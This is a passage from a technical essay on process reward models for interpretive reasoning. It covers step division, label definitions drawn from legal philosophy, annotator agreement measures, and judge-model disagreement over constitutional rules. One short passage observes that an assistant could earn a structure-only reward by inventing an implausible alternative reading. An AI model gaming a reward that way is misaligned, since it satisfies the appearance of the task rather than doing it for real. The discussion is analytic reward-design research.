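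One of the resulting PRMs beat two PRMs built on other divisions in three of four mathematical comparisons, and its training data cost less than 70% as much to build. The models also differed in their training data, so the division may not explain the whole improvement. Liu and colleagues then tested how much the position of a score matters by using several PRMs to pick the best of 64 solutions and reading their scores at different places. Moving from low-confidence tokens to five random positions changed accuracy from 90.45% to 90.22% for one of their two PRMs and from 85.82% to 86.96% for the other. Math-Shepherd, which normally gives its scores at line breaks, went from 86.50% to 86.20%. In mathematics, then, a trained PRM's accuracy depends little on where people read its scores. The example of unit 3 is a reason to doubt that this would also be true in interpretation.

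A model's uncertainty about what to write is also an imperfect sign of an interpretive choice. The model may be uncertain whether to write "superseded" or "outdated", which makes little difference here, but confident that "old" means old by date. The second case is more dangerous, and it would produce no step boundary.

*Believe Your Model* reports an experiment that divided reasoning at tokens with high entropy, a related measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The steps were too short, so the researchers had to impose a minimum length of 200.

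*AdaptiveStep*, which appeared a month after DeepSeek's paper, answers part of that paper's objection by placing cuts automatically, so nobody has to define a step in words. But the team tested it only on mathematics and code, and labelled each step by whether any of eight rollouts from it reached a correct answer or passed a program's tests. It is a way to divide text when an answer key is available, but neither it nor the blank-line definitions in the two 2026 papers establishes what a step in general reasoning is.

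### Fixed stages in criminal judgments

Someone who knows the domain can instead decide in advance which units a piece of reasoning should contain. Law students, for example, often learn to write in the order of issue, rule, application and conclusion. *JPO*, whose overall reward the previous section introduced, uses a comparable scheme for Chinese criminal cases. Its four stages are:

1. fact extraction, which lists the key facts of the case;
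2. statutory analysis, which matches those facts to articles of the criminal law;
3. charge determination, which names the offence;
4. sentence prediction, which starts from the statutory range and adjusts for circumstances such as a confession.

The reward for structure checks that each stage is present and long enough:

$$R_{\text{structure}} = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{I}(G_k)\, \min(\log(1+\eta\,\ell_k),\, 1)$$

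The indicator $\mathbb{I}(G_k)$ is 1 if stage $k$ appears and 0 if it doesn't. The length $\ell_k$ is the stage's actual length divided by a target minimum, $w_k$ is the stage's weight, and $\eta$ controls how quickly credit grows with length. If $\eta$ is 1, a stage at the target minimum earns about 69% of its credit, and a stage 1.72 times that long or longer earns all of it.

The reward for consistency is the average of three scores, one for each pair of neighbouring stages:

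- Facts to article: a simple statistical classifier, trained on past cases, estimates how probable the cited article is given the facts of the case.
- Article to charge: a table gives 2 points if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if the connection is indirect and 0 otherwise. The total is then scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Charge to sentence: a bell curve fitted to past sentences for the charge shows how typical the predicted sentence is. A sentence at the peak scores 1.

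These scores can catch a charge that doesn't belong with the cited article, or a ten-year sentence for an offence that usually brings ten months. But the program takes the article, charge and sentence from a short answer block at the end of the response. It doesn't read the prose of the stages, so the consistency score applies only to the final labels.

One of the paper's examples shows what this misses. A man argues with his neighbour over drainage pipes and pushes him, and the neighbour breaks a leg. In the statutory stage, the model writes that the man pushed him intentionally and that this satisfies the element of intentional injury. But a person can push someone on purpose without meaning to injure them, so the model assumes a reading of "intentional" without arguing for it. In the sentencing stage, it relies on a voluntary surrender that doesn't appear in the printed case description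 (which may be abridged). Neither flaw affects the consistency score, which would be the same for any reasoning about this case that ended in the same article, charge and ten-month sentence.

*JPO* acknowledges that its rewards don't fully capture the interpretive steps, which explain why particular facts satisfy a statute or why a neighbouring charge doesn't apply. *JPO* argues that the scores still track quality. Three legal experts rated the stages in 800 cases without knowing which model had written them, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at between 0.64 and 0.72. Since the automatic scores depend only on the final labels, this mainly shows that sensible labels and sound reasoning tend to occur together. It gives little assurance about a response with the right labels and bad reasoning. Training did seem to improve the prose, as the experts accepted 81% of the statutory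 analyses after reinforcement learning, compared with 66% before.

The paper also compares four ways of dividing the reasoning into steps and adapts the rewards to each. The score below measures how close the predicted sentence came to the court's, where 1 is perfect.

| Division | Sentence score |
|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 0.503 |
| Three stages (facts, elements, charge) | 0.517 |
| Tree of legal issues | 0.525 |
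| Four stages | 0.551 |

Dividing the reasoning into fixed units helped, and the four-stage version helped most. Part of its advantage probably comes from the fact that the test was on sentencing, which the four-stage version treats as a separate stage with its own reward. The comparison also uses the court's decision as the answer key for both training and the final score.

Fixed stages also have the advantage of imposing an order. When the model that wrote the example reasoning was free to start from the known judgment, it produced explanations that worked backwards from that judgment. Requiring it to reason forward from the facts made the model trained on its examples more responsive to those facts. In a test on 500 cases, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, and checked whether the output changed in the direction the law would require. It did 83%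 of the time after training on forward explanations and 60% of the time after training on backward ones.

The same order conflicts with the hermeneutic circle. Which facts are important depends on which article might apply, but the template puts the facts first and has no step for returning to them.

In *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Xie and colleagues use a looser version of fixed units for calculating compensation. They reward a response for the share of required legal terms it contains, such as "liability" and "insurance" in traffic cases. They chose this partly because legal interpretations vary so much that annotating steps is expensive and inconsistent. Their reward avoids that problem by ignoring what the response concludes about liability, so it doesn't distinguish right conclusions from wrong ones.

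A template for the shared folder might ask for the possible readings, the considerations for each, the choice and the action. This would at least stop an assistant from skipping the first stage. But if the reward depended only on whether each stage was present and how long it was, the assistant could easily earn it by inventing a second reading that nobody would hold. To catch this, a person or a judge model with written criteria would have to read each stage's content.

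### Scoring only the choice of a reading

The remaining option is to score only the points where the reasoning adopts, rejects or replaces a reading. Each unit would run from the first mention of the competing readings to the choice between them, including the reasons for that choice. Unit A in the folder example already fits this definition.

This keeps each claim together with its support and uses the labelling budget for interpretation. It also handles revision, since a change of mind becomes a new unit with its own reasons. Some revisions would be easy to find. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, found that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reconsidered something it had written.

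Choices that the assistant makes without stating them are harder to label. If an assistant takes "old" to mean old by date and never mentions an alternative, it has made the most important choice in the task, but there is no sentence stating that choice to label. One solution is to attach the label to the first sentence that makes sense under only one reading, such as "I will archive everything last saved before March." Labellers would then have to notice the reading that the assistant missed, which takes more skill than judging a written argument, and they might disagree about where the choice occurred.

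None of these studies tests this kind of division on interpretive reasoning, so the case for it rests on examples like the folder. It still looks like the best starting point for a dataset. A person or a model could split the text at blank lines, then merge the pieces until every claim is in the same piece as its reason. Two people should divide the same sample independently before anyone labels it. If they divide it in different places, later disagreements about a label may only mean that the labellers were judging different units.

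## Deciding what a label on an interpretive step means

Once the assistant's reasoning about the shared folder is divided into steps, a labeller still has to know what a positive label on a step means. Researchers' instructions for mathematics define this, but their definitions work for only some of the five steps.

### The folder example under the mathematical definitions

Zeng and colleagues based the labelling prompt for VersaPRM on the PRM800K instructions and gave it to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It defines three categories:

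- GOOD: the step is correct, fits what came before and takes a sensible direction. The labeller can also verify it from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference.
- OK: the step is correct and verifiable but adds little.
- BAD: the step is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or a dead end. A step that contradicts the known answer counts as incorrect.

The team treated GOOD and OK as the same positive label in training.

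The assistant's first step, that "old" may mean old by date or superseded, is easy to label. A labeller can confirm both senses in a dictionary and mark the step GOOD, or perhaps OK if they found the instruction clear anyway. Step 3, that one of the old files is the only signed copy, is just as easy to label.

Step 2, that the words "before the client sees it" favour "superseded", is harder to label because no calculation or reference book can confirm it. Both GOOD and OK require a verifiable step, and the paper summarises BAD as covering "incorrect, unverifiable, or irrelevant steps", so a labeller must mark step 2 BAD even if they think it is a sound argument. A lenient labeller might object that the prompt's entry for BAD describes steps that are hard to confirm "due to poor explanation", and that step 2 is well explained, but then step 2 would fit none of the three categories.

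Under the first-error rule, this one label would also remove the rest of the response from the training data, including the signed copy, the decision to keep it and the suggestion to ask. Any later change of mind would be lost too, although the prompt allows a GOOD step to correct an earlier mistake. Another assistant might list the files' dates and archive the older ones without discussing what "old" means. Its reasoning would contain only checkable statements, so it could keep all its positive labels. A PRM trained on such data would probably learn to score assistants higher when they don't explain how they read an instruction.

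Requiring verifiable steps makes more sense for exam questions with known answers. When Zeng and colleagues removed the answer and the definitions from the prompt, their agreement with the model on 30 responses it had originally labelled as free of errors fell from 83% to 7%, apparently because the model now found errors in almost all of them. Since the team removed both at once, the test doesn't show how well the definitions would work alone, which is all a project on ambiguous instructions would have.

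Steps 4 and 5 are hard to label for different reasons. Step 4, "So that file should stay", would be BAD if it contradicted the correct answer, but the folder has no answer key. It also doesn't strictly follow from step 3, since a signed contract can be out of date. Step 5 recommends asking first or archiving. A labeller could reasonably call this a dead end, because asking the examiner in an exam is a way of not answering, but in an office it may be the most useful part of the response.

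The PRM800K definitions are inconsistent about step 2. The 30-second limit in the written instructions rules it out. In an appendix to their paper, Lightman and colleagues instead accept a step as at least neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable and correct and "contains only computations that can be verified easily". Step 2 contains no computations, so it meets the last condition, and its label depends on what "correct" means for an argument about someone's purpose.

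### Labels are conventions in mathematics too

Lightman and colleagues also define "neutral" in two ways. In the body of the paper it marks ambiguity, but in the appendix it marks a correct step that makes no progress towards the solution. Labellers could apply either definition consistently, but the two definitions would not always produce the same label.

Researchers also disagree about steps that are true but unjustified. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. If the program rejected a formal step, a second model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the syntax. *LeanPRM* labelled the first mathematical failure and every later step incorrect. Under this convention, a true statement is an error if the proof hasn't justified it.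 Unjustified assumptions were the most common failure in the paper's data.

The convention can produce surprising labels. The nineteenth and last step of one proof is "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i." The definition is valid, but the step is labeled "incorrect" because the proof ends there without reaching its conclusion.

Other researchers are more lenient. *ProcessBench* (2024) counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines an error as a false claim and doesn't label a plausible claim false just because its support is incomplete.

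These differences may have affected a comparison of verifiers, models trained to label the steps of a proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same method to train one verifier on their Lean-based labels and another on PRM800K. The Lean-based verifier did better on four of five benchmarks but scored lower on ProcessBench, with 74.9 against 83.0. The researchers suspect that most of this gap comes from the labelling convention, because their verifier should reject true but unjustified steps that ProcessBench accepts, but they say they haven't tested this directly.

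Their evidence comes from a longer training run, in which they counted how often the verifier flagged a step before the first error marked in ProcessBench. The count rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three checkpoints, as their explanation predicts, but only the last two checkpoints share training data. There are other possible causes. ProcessBench's solutions resemble those in PRM800K, which would favour the other verifier. Some of the Lean-based labels are also wrong. In a blind check, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions to be correct and justified, so the verifier may have learned to flag some sound steps. The researchers suggest auditing the early flags to settle the question.

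Step 2 in the folder example is also a plausible claim with incomplete support. It would be an error under the Lean-based convention but not under the one in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Under ProcessBench's rule, the label would depend on whether the missing support affects the conclusion's validity. Mathematicians who disagree about a gap in a proof usually agree on what would fill it, but two people who disagree about step 2 may not agree on what further support it needs.

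### Three situations behind "no ground truth"

When people say that interpretation has no ground truth, they may mean that a fact is missing, that several readings are acceptable, or that people disagree about what would make a reading right. Each situation needs a different labelling policy.

A missing fact is the easiest to deal with. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) analyses what a speaker means as an effect the speaker intends to produce in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. In the folder example, the user intends the assistant to recognise that the user wants certain files deleted, and to delete them for that reason. If the user had particular files in mind, the instruction has a correct reading, and a labeller could find it by asking the user.

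When nobody can ask the speaker, Grice presumes that speakers mean what their words normally convey, and he settles doubtful cases by the context and the speaker's obvious purpose. In his example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. Step 2 is an argument of this kind. But Grice doesn't treat the speaker's further purposes as part of the meaning. The user's wish to stop outdated text from reaching the client is only evidence about which files the user meant, so two labellers could agree about the purpose and still disagree about the files.

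Asking the user also has limits. Grice observed that when people ask a philosopher to explain an unclear passage in his own work, his answer may be "more like a decision" than a memory. He considered such cases special, but they may be common with instructions to software. Someone who typed the instruction in a few seconds may never have thought about the signed copy. The assistant should follow whatever the user now decides, but that decision doesn't show whether step 4 was right when the assistant wrote it.

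If the user had no particular files in mind, several readings may be acceptable. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, a feature he later called open texture. In the penumbra, someone has to take responsibility for deciding, because logic alone doesn't settle the case. But he didn't think every decision was equally good. He wrote that an argument for not counting an aeroplane as a vehicle under the rule can be sound "without being logically conclusive".

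On Hart's view, a labeller should mark a step wrong if it takes "vehicle" to exclude ordinary cars. For bicycles, the labeller could give positive labels to good arguments on both sides and negative labels to bad ones. If the project needs a single answer, whoever runs it can choose one and add it to the labelling guide. Later labellers would follow it, but earlier labellers who chose differently would not have been wrong.

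The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing in *No Right Answer?* (1978) that hard cases have right answers. He compared legal interpretation to writing a chapter of a novel that other people have begun. The new author has to fit the existing chapters and make the whole novel the best it can be, according to a summary by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quoted in the blog post *dworkin does dallas* (2013). A judge should likewise look for the principle that best justifies the existing statutes and decisions. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, points out that this doesn't mean most judges will find the right answer. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who would always find it.

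Labellers who followed Dworkin would give a positive label to at most one of two opposite conclusions about bicycles. If they disagreed, some would be mistaken, possibly the majority. They would therefore need as much of the record as possible, such as the park's other rules and past decisions about them or, in the folder example, the user's earlier messages and the office's usual practice. Whoever resolved a disagreement would ask which reading best fits and justifies that record, and could side with a well-argued minority.

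The two views also give different meanings to a PRM's score. Suppose six of ten labellers accept step 2 and four reject it. With the training loss from the opening section, the average loss over their labels is

$$-0.6\log r - 0.4\log(1-r)$$

which is smallest when the score $r$ is 0.6. On Hart's view, if the case is in the penumbra, this score reports how many labellers found the argument acceptable. On Dworkin's view, there is a further question of whether they were right, and 0.6 is at best a rough estimate of the probability that the step is correct.

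Neither view is easy to apply. An essay in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association calls Hart's position very plausible and discusses disagreement about values as a challenge to Dworkin's. Two careful labellers using Dworkin's method might justify the same record by different principles and reach different answers. The method also helps less with a one-line instruction than with a statute, because the instruction has much less history to fit. Labellers who follow Hart have to decide where the core ends, and they may disagree about that too. Hart's approach seems more practical for the folder, while Dworkin's is more attractive for a company policy with years of recorded decisions.

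People may also agree on all the facts and disagree about the standard for a right reading. Schauer (2008) describes a reply to Hart in which the legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether the park rule would forbid mounting a military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. A truck is an ordinary example of a vehicle, so someone who goes by the rule's wording would say the memorial breaks it. Someone who thinks the rule exists to keep traffic away from people in the park would say it doesn't, and more information about the truck would not help them agree.

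The same can happen with instructions. Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, explains that Grice separated what a sentence means, what a speaker said by uttering it and what the speaker meant. If one labeller judges step 2 by what the sentence about the folder means and another by what the user intended, they may disagree without either making an error. A labelling guide has to specify which standard to use to prevent this.

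A small pilot that asks users what they meant could help a team find out why its labellers disagree. If users quickly give a definite answer, the labellers were missing a fact. If users say either reading would have been fine, both should count as acceptable. If labellers still disagree after hearing the user's answer, they are probably using different standards.

### Five possible meanings of a positive label

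A positive label could mean that the step takes the instruction as the user intended it. Asking the user would settle a dispute, and messages the user wrote before the assistant acted might too. Labellers should ask before the user sees the assistant's reasoning, because a persuasive step 2 could influence the answer. These labels have a clear basis, but they cover only steps that adopt or reject a reading. They can also penalise good reasoning. If the user meant old by date, step 2 would be labelled negative even if everything available to the assistant pointed to a different meaning.

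The label could instead mean that the text and context support the step. When labellers disagree, each would cite evidence from the instruction, earlier messages or facts about the folder, and a third person with the same material would judge whether that evidence supports the step. For example, a complaint from the user about clients quoting outdated figures would support step 2, while a request for a tidier folder would count against it. Labellers would still sometimes disagree about how much support is enough, and they could mark those steps neutral.

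A more permissive label would mean only that a reasonable interpreter could take the step. Competent readers would independently judge whether the step is acceptable, and one objection would not be enough for a negative label. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failures in coding agents, uses a similarly tolerant rule. Its annotators mark an error only when an agent has settled on a flawed direction, not when it explores several hypotheses, even if some are incorrect. The permissive label works well for step 1, which only proposes readings. But a step that chose "old by date" might also be positive under this standard, and a PRM can't learn much about choosing between readings if steps that choose different readings get the same label.

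The label could also record whether the step follows a required procedure. For example, an assistant might have to:

- name the competing readings;
- give a reason from the text or context for preferring one;
- check the affected files;
- state which reading each decision depends on;
- ask before doing anything irreversible.

Labellers could settle most disputes by comparing the response with this list. But an assistant can meet every requirement and still read the instruction badly, as with *JPO*'s reward for structure. Step 4 has the opposite problem, since keeping the signed copy is sensible but the step breaks the procedure by not stating which reading it depends on.

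Finally, a positive label could mean that the step is better than a stated alternative. A labeller would see "So that file should stay" next to "So that file should go too" and choose one. If two labellers disagreed, each could point to a specific advantage of one step, but they would still need one of the standards above to decide whether that advantage mattered. The label also depends heavily on the alternative, since even a poor step can beat a worse one. Good alternatives take work to produce. In the first phase of PRM800K, which supplied about 5% of the labels, Lightman and colleagues collected labels for several alternatives at each step and found that many of the alternatives were repetitive.

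The table below labels the five steps under each meaning. The labels are based on the assumptions that the folder has no backups and that the user replies, "I meant superseded versions, but I hadn't thought about the signed copy." The alternatives used for the last column come from a hastier assistant, which writes that "old" means old by date, that the mention of the client makes no difference, that the folder contains twelve old files, that the signed copy should be deleted too, and that it should delete everything now.

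| Step | Intended reading | Supported by text and context | Reasonable interpreter | Required procedure | Better than alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Old" has two senses | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 2. The client clause favours "superseded" | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 3. One file is the only signed copy | No label | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
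| 4. That file should stay | No label | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 5. Ask first, or archive | No label | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Step 4 is neutral in the second column because nothing in the instruction or folder shows that the signed copy is still needed. Its label changes the most across the table. Step 2's label would also change if the user had meant "old" by date, but only in the first column.

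Support from text and context looks like the best main standard for training a PRM on instructions like this one. Labellers can judge it from the instruction, the context and the reasoning so far, all of which the PRM can also have when it scores the step. The PRM won't have the user's later explanation, but asking users is still a useful check on the labels. If steps labelled well supported match users' intentions no more often than other steps, the labellers are probably judging support badly.

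A labelling guide also needs a rule for steps that build on a reading the labeller rejects. Suppose the assistant had decided that "old" means old by date and then written, "The signed copy was saved last week, so it is not old." Under the Lean-based convention, this step would count as wrong only because it comes after an error.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses a more careful rule. A step that follows an error is still labelled correct if it only restates or organises the earlier reasoning, but incorrect if it uses the error as a premise for a new conclusion. This works well if the error is plainly factual, such as hearing a dog bark that isn't in the recording.

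It is too harsh when the earlier reading was weaker than its rival but still defensible. The labeller could instead assume that "old" means old by date and ask whether the step about the signed copy follows. That step does follow, so it would get a positive label. Any objection to the reading would affect only the label on the step where that reading was chosen.

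## Collecting labels from people who disagree

Two careful people can label the same step differently, even if the labelling guide defines a positive label as "supported by the instruction and its context". One accepts that the words "before the client sees it" support the "superseded" reading, while the other thinks the user only wanted a tidy folder. A team that builds a PRM from such labels has to measure how often labellers disagree, find out why, and decide what to train on when they do.

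### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 steps. Each accepts 85 and rejects 15, and they give the same label to 80 steps. That is only 5.5 percentage points more agreement than chance would produce. Two people who each accepted 85% of steps at random would both accept a step 72.25% of the time and both reject it 2.25% of the time, so their labels would match on 74.5% of steps.

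Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means that the labellers agreed perfectly, 0 means that they agreed as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means that they agreed less often than that. Researchers conventionally call values from about 0.2 to 0.4 "fair" and those from about 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial".

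In the counts behind the 0.22, both labellers accept 75 steps, both reject five, and each rejects ten more that the other accepts. Of the 25 steps that at least one labeller rejects, both reject only five. A PRM is meant to find bad steps, and these two people would mostly teach it to find different ones.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both labellers had accepted half of the steps and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. A low value can therefore mean that nearly all the steps were acceptable, so a team should also publish the counts.

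### Two judge models on the same steps

A recent step-labelling project had almost the same raw agreement as the example but a much higher kappa. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a PRM for agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. A judge model, QwQ-32B, marked each step good or bad. To check its labels, the researchers had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 of the steps under the same written criteria. The two models agreed on 80.56% of steps. Each had marked only a little over half of them good, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was 0.61.

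The overall figure combines three types of step:

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Intermediate reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The models agreed well about answers but barely better than chance about reasoning. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement about reasoning to how subjective it is to judge whether a piece of reasoning adds anything new and useful. This sounds a lot like the difficulty with interpretive steps, yet it arose on questions with known answers, which QwQ-32B saw when it labelled the steps.

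But the audit compared two judge models, not people, and only 50 of its steps, a tenth of the total, were reasoning steps. With so few, sampling error alone could put the true kappa anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. Even 0.4 is below the kappa for search steps, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The reasoning steps may also be unusual, since steps of pure reasoning make up only about 0.5% of the project's training data.

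The research team also labelled 50 complete trajectories by hand and matched QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. They report no kappa and no breakdown by type of step, so the check doesn't show whether people would agree with the model, or with one another, about reasoning.

### Legal experts reading the same facts

The closest human evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has violated an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave two experts in human rights law the facts of 40 cases. For each article the applicant relied on, the experts predicted whether the Court found a violation and highlighted the passages that supported their prediction. The researchers didn't tell them the outcome, because an expert who disagrees with the Court may give a distorted explanation of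 its decision. Both experts had experience of the Court, one as a case lawyer and the other as a trainee. They had also practised on ten other cases and helped to refine the guidelines for the task.

They still agreed only weakly. Across 76 case-article pairs, kappa for individual words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. The average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert highlighted 485 and the other 373. Since both left most of the text unmarked, their raw agreement was probably 80% or more, much as in the invented example.

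Highlighted facts are not step labels, and word-level kappa can understate or overstate agreement. It falls if two people choose the same fact but one highlights the whole sentence. It can also miss a disagreement because, as Xu and colleagues point out, two experts may highlight the same passage for different reasons.

The study's analysis of why the experts disagreed is more useful. The researchers listed several possible causes, including real ambiguity in the law, unclear writing, missing context, carelessness, personal views and changes in the law over time. They then chose measurable stand-ins for some of these and compared how much the experts agreed when each one was present and when it was absent.

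Missing context had the clearest effect. The Court's database often records only the main complaints in a case, so the researchers added the missing ones by hand. Kappa averaged 0.086 for the added complaints, which were probably secondary, and 0.278 for the rest. The experts explained that they needed to know which complaints were central. Agreement was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.150 against 0.260). That article has many parts, and the task didn't specify which part the applicant had relied on.

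The proxies for legal ambiguity gave more surprising results. The experts agreed more on cases where the judges had split than on unanimous ones (0.344 against 0.218), and about equally on cases the Court lists as important and those it doesn't. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled since those judgments. This is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result, and a split vote several years ago may be a poor measure of what experts find ambiguous now.

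The researchers ran seven of these comparisons on 76 combinations, many of which share a case, so the results need some caution. Only those for missing complaints and split votes would remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests. The paper also reports higher agreement when the experts predicted different outcomes, but it gives two incompatible descriptions of how that variable was coded, so the true result may be the reverse.

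The finding about context is encouraging for the shared folder case, because a labelling team can supply that context. It can tell labellers who the client is, what the user said last week and whether anyone still needs the signed copy. If the labellers still disagree after knowing all this, their disagreement is more likely to be about interpretation.

A newer study shows how much work it takes to agree on what "support" means. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, asked whether the passages that software picks out of a case justify a finding that the state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. (The disagreement in the title is between experts and software.) Four legal experts labelled three decisions independently, met to discuss their differences and revised the guidelines. They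 repeated this with four, two and then three more decisions, using twelve in all to reach the final guidelines. Among other things, they had to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion, and they settled on a low threshold, under which a passage can support a conclusion without being enough to establish it.

Under the guidelines, experts also labelled each passage separately, which is the nearest equivalent to a step label. Namazov and colleagues found those labels too uninformative for their purpose and based their results on judgments of all the passages from a case together. This may be partly because the software often extracted meaningless fragments such as "stated that, based". Still, it is a reason to doubt that labellers will find "supported by the instruction and its context" clear without further explanation.

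One expert then judged 30 sets of passages, and the researchers compared these judgments with those of three open judge models. The highest agreement was a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), from Llama-3.1-70B, on whether the passages were sufficient to infer a violation. The same model scored 0.29 on whether the passages supported a violation at all, and its agreement fell on both questions when the researchers gave it examples of the expert's assessments. Because only one expert judged the passages, these figures can't separate the models' mistakes from views of the expert that other experts wouldn't share.

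None of this measures how often people agree about interpretive steps in a language model's reasoning, and we know of no published kappa for that. A project would have to measure it in a pilot.

### Five judges and 56 rules

Ambiguous rules cause a related problem when language models do the judging. In 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles used in training. The training method, constitutional AI, includes a step in which one model judges which of two responses better follows a principle, and another model is then trained on those judgments. If the judging model interprets a principle oddly, that interpretation becomes part of the training signal.

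He and colleagues, whose elevator example appeared in the opening section, measured how much such readings vary. They turned 56 principles from the constitution into rules for a single response, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether 1,000 chatbot responses from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, complied with each rule.

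At least one judge dissented on more than half of the responses for 20 of the 56 rules, and on more than 85% for two of them. One of these two rules requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because a response counts as disputed if even one of the five judges dissents. If each judge independently departed from a shared view only 13% of the time, all five would agree on only about half of the responses. The judges also had to answer yes or no, with no option for rules that didn't apply. It is unclear how they should judge a pancake recipe against a rule about equality, and many ordinary conversations are just as unrelated to the rule they are judged against. Some of the dissent is therefore probably about whether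 a response complies with a rule if it never touches on the rule's subject, a narrow question of interpretation that one more sentence in the rule could settle.

### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

He and colleagues needed a measure that works for any number of judges, so they used Shannon entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who give judgment $y$ on a scenario $s$ under a set of rules $C$, the disagreement is

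$$D_C(s) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

With a yes-or-no question, the result lies between 0 bits, when everyone agrees, and 1 bit, when the interpreters split evenly. For twelve interpreters who split 11 to 1, it is

$$-\tfrac{11}{12}\log_2\tfrac{11}{12} - \tfrac{1}{12}\log_2\tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.12 + 0.30 \approx 0.41$$

| Split among 12 interpreters | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | 0 |
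| 11 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 8 to 4 | 0.92 |
| 6 to 6 | 1 |

The first dissenter adds much more to entropy than later ones do, so entropy is sensitive to a single eccentric judge. It is also the same whether eleven interpreters say yes or eleven say no, so a rule can reach zero entropy because everyone agrees that responses comply with it or because everyone agrees that they don't.

Unlike kappa, entropy does not correct for chance agreement. Kappa is better for deciding whether two labellers are applying the same standard across a whole dataset, while entropy is useful for finding the steps on which a panel disagrees.

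### Telling the judges how to read

He and colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement by telling the judges how to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve interpretive strategies modelled on the way lawyers read statutes. The "narrow" strategy corresponds to textualism, which keeps to the words of a law, and the "broad" strategy to purposivism, which looks to its purpose. The other ten come from more specific canons (rules of thumb for reading legal texts):

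- ordinary meaning, grammar, consistent usage and surplus meaning, which concern the wording;
- general terms, omitted cases and negative implication, which concern what the wording covers;
- reading the whole principle, harmonising its parts and preferring the specific to the general, which concern how different provisions fit together.

Under negative implication, mentioning one thing is a sign that the writer meant to exclude others, so "from the shared folder" would suggest leaving drafts elsewhere alone. A narrow reader might delete only files labelled as drafts, while a broad reader might remove anything that could mislead the client, whatever its label.

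The researchers repeated the test on 5,000 responses for the five rules on which the judges had disagreed most, once without a strategy and once with each of the twelve. Average entropy was highest or nearly highest without a strategy for all five rules. Most strategies helped with the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, the models tended to read the rules broadly, but for some rules most of them gave narrow readings.

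The paper also argues, incorrectly, that a smaller set of permitted strategies can't produce more entropy than a larger one. If twelve interpreters split 11 to 1 and a team keeps only the dissenter and one of the others, the entropy rises from 0.41 bits to 1 bit. A team is certain to remove the disagreement only if it imposes one strategy and everyone applies it in the same way. The case for fixing a strategy therefore rests on the experiment, which involved models rather than people, and two human textualists could still disagree about the ordinary meaning of "old".

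### Rewriting the rule

The other option is to change the rule, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations to clarify a vague statute. For this option, He and colleagues created twelve interpreters by prompting a single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, with each of the twelve strategies. They chose the five rules with the highest entropy among these interpreters and collected responses with entropy of at least 0.9 bits, which meant that at least four of the twelve interpreters had dissented.

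A smaller model then rewrote the rules. In one version, it was given three of the disputed responses and generated ten revisions, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy. The program repeated this process for up to ten rounds. In the other version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering the entropy and for staying close to the original text. Seven people compared the revisions with the originals, and the researchers selected revisions that most of the seven thought did not substantially change the meaning.

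The table gives the average entropy on 5,000 responses that the rewriting process hadn't used.

| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
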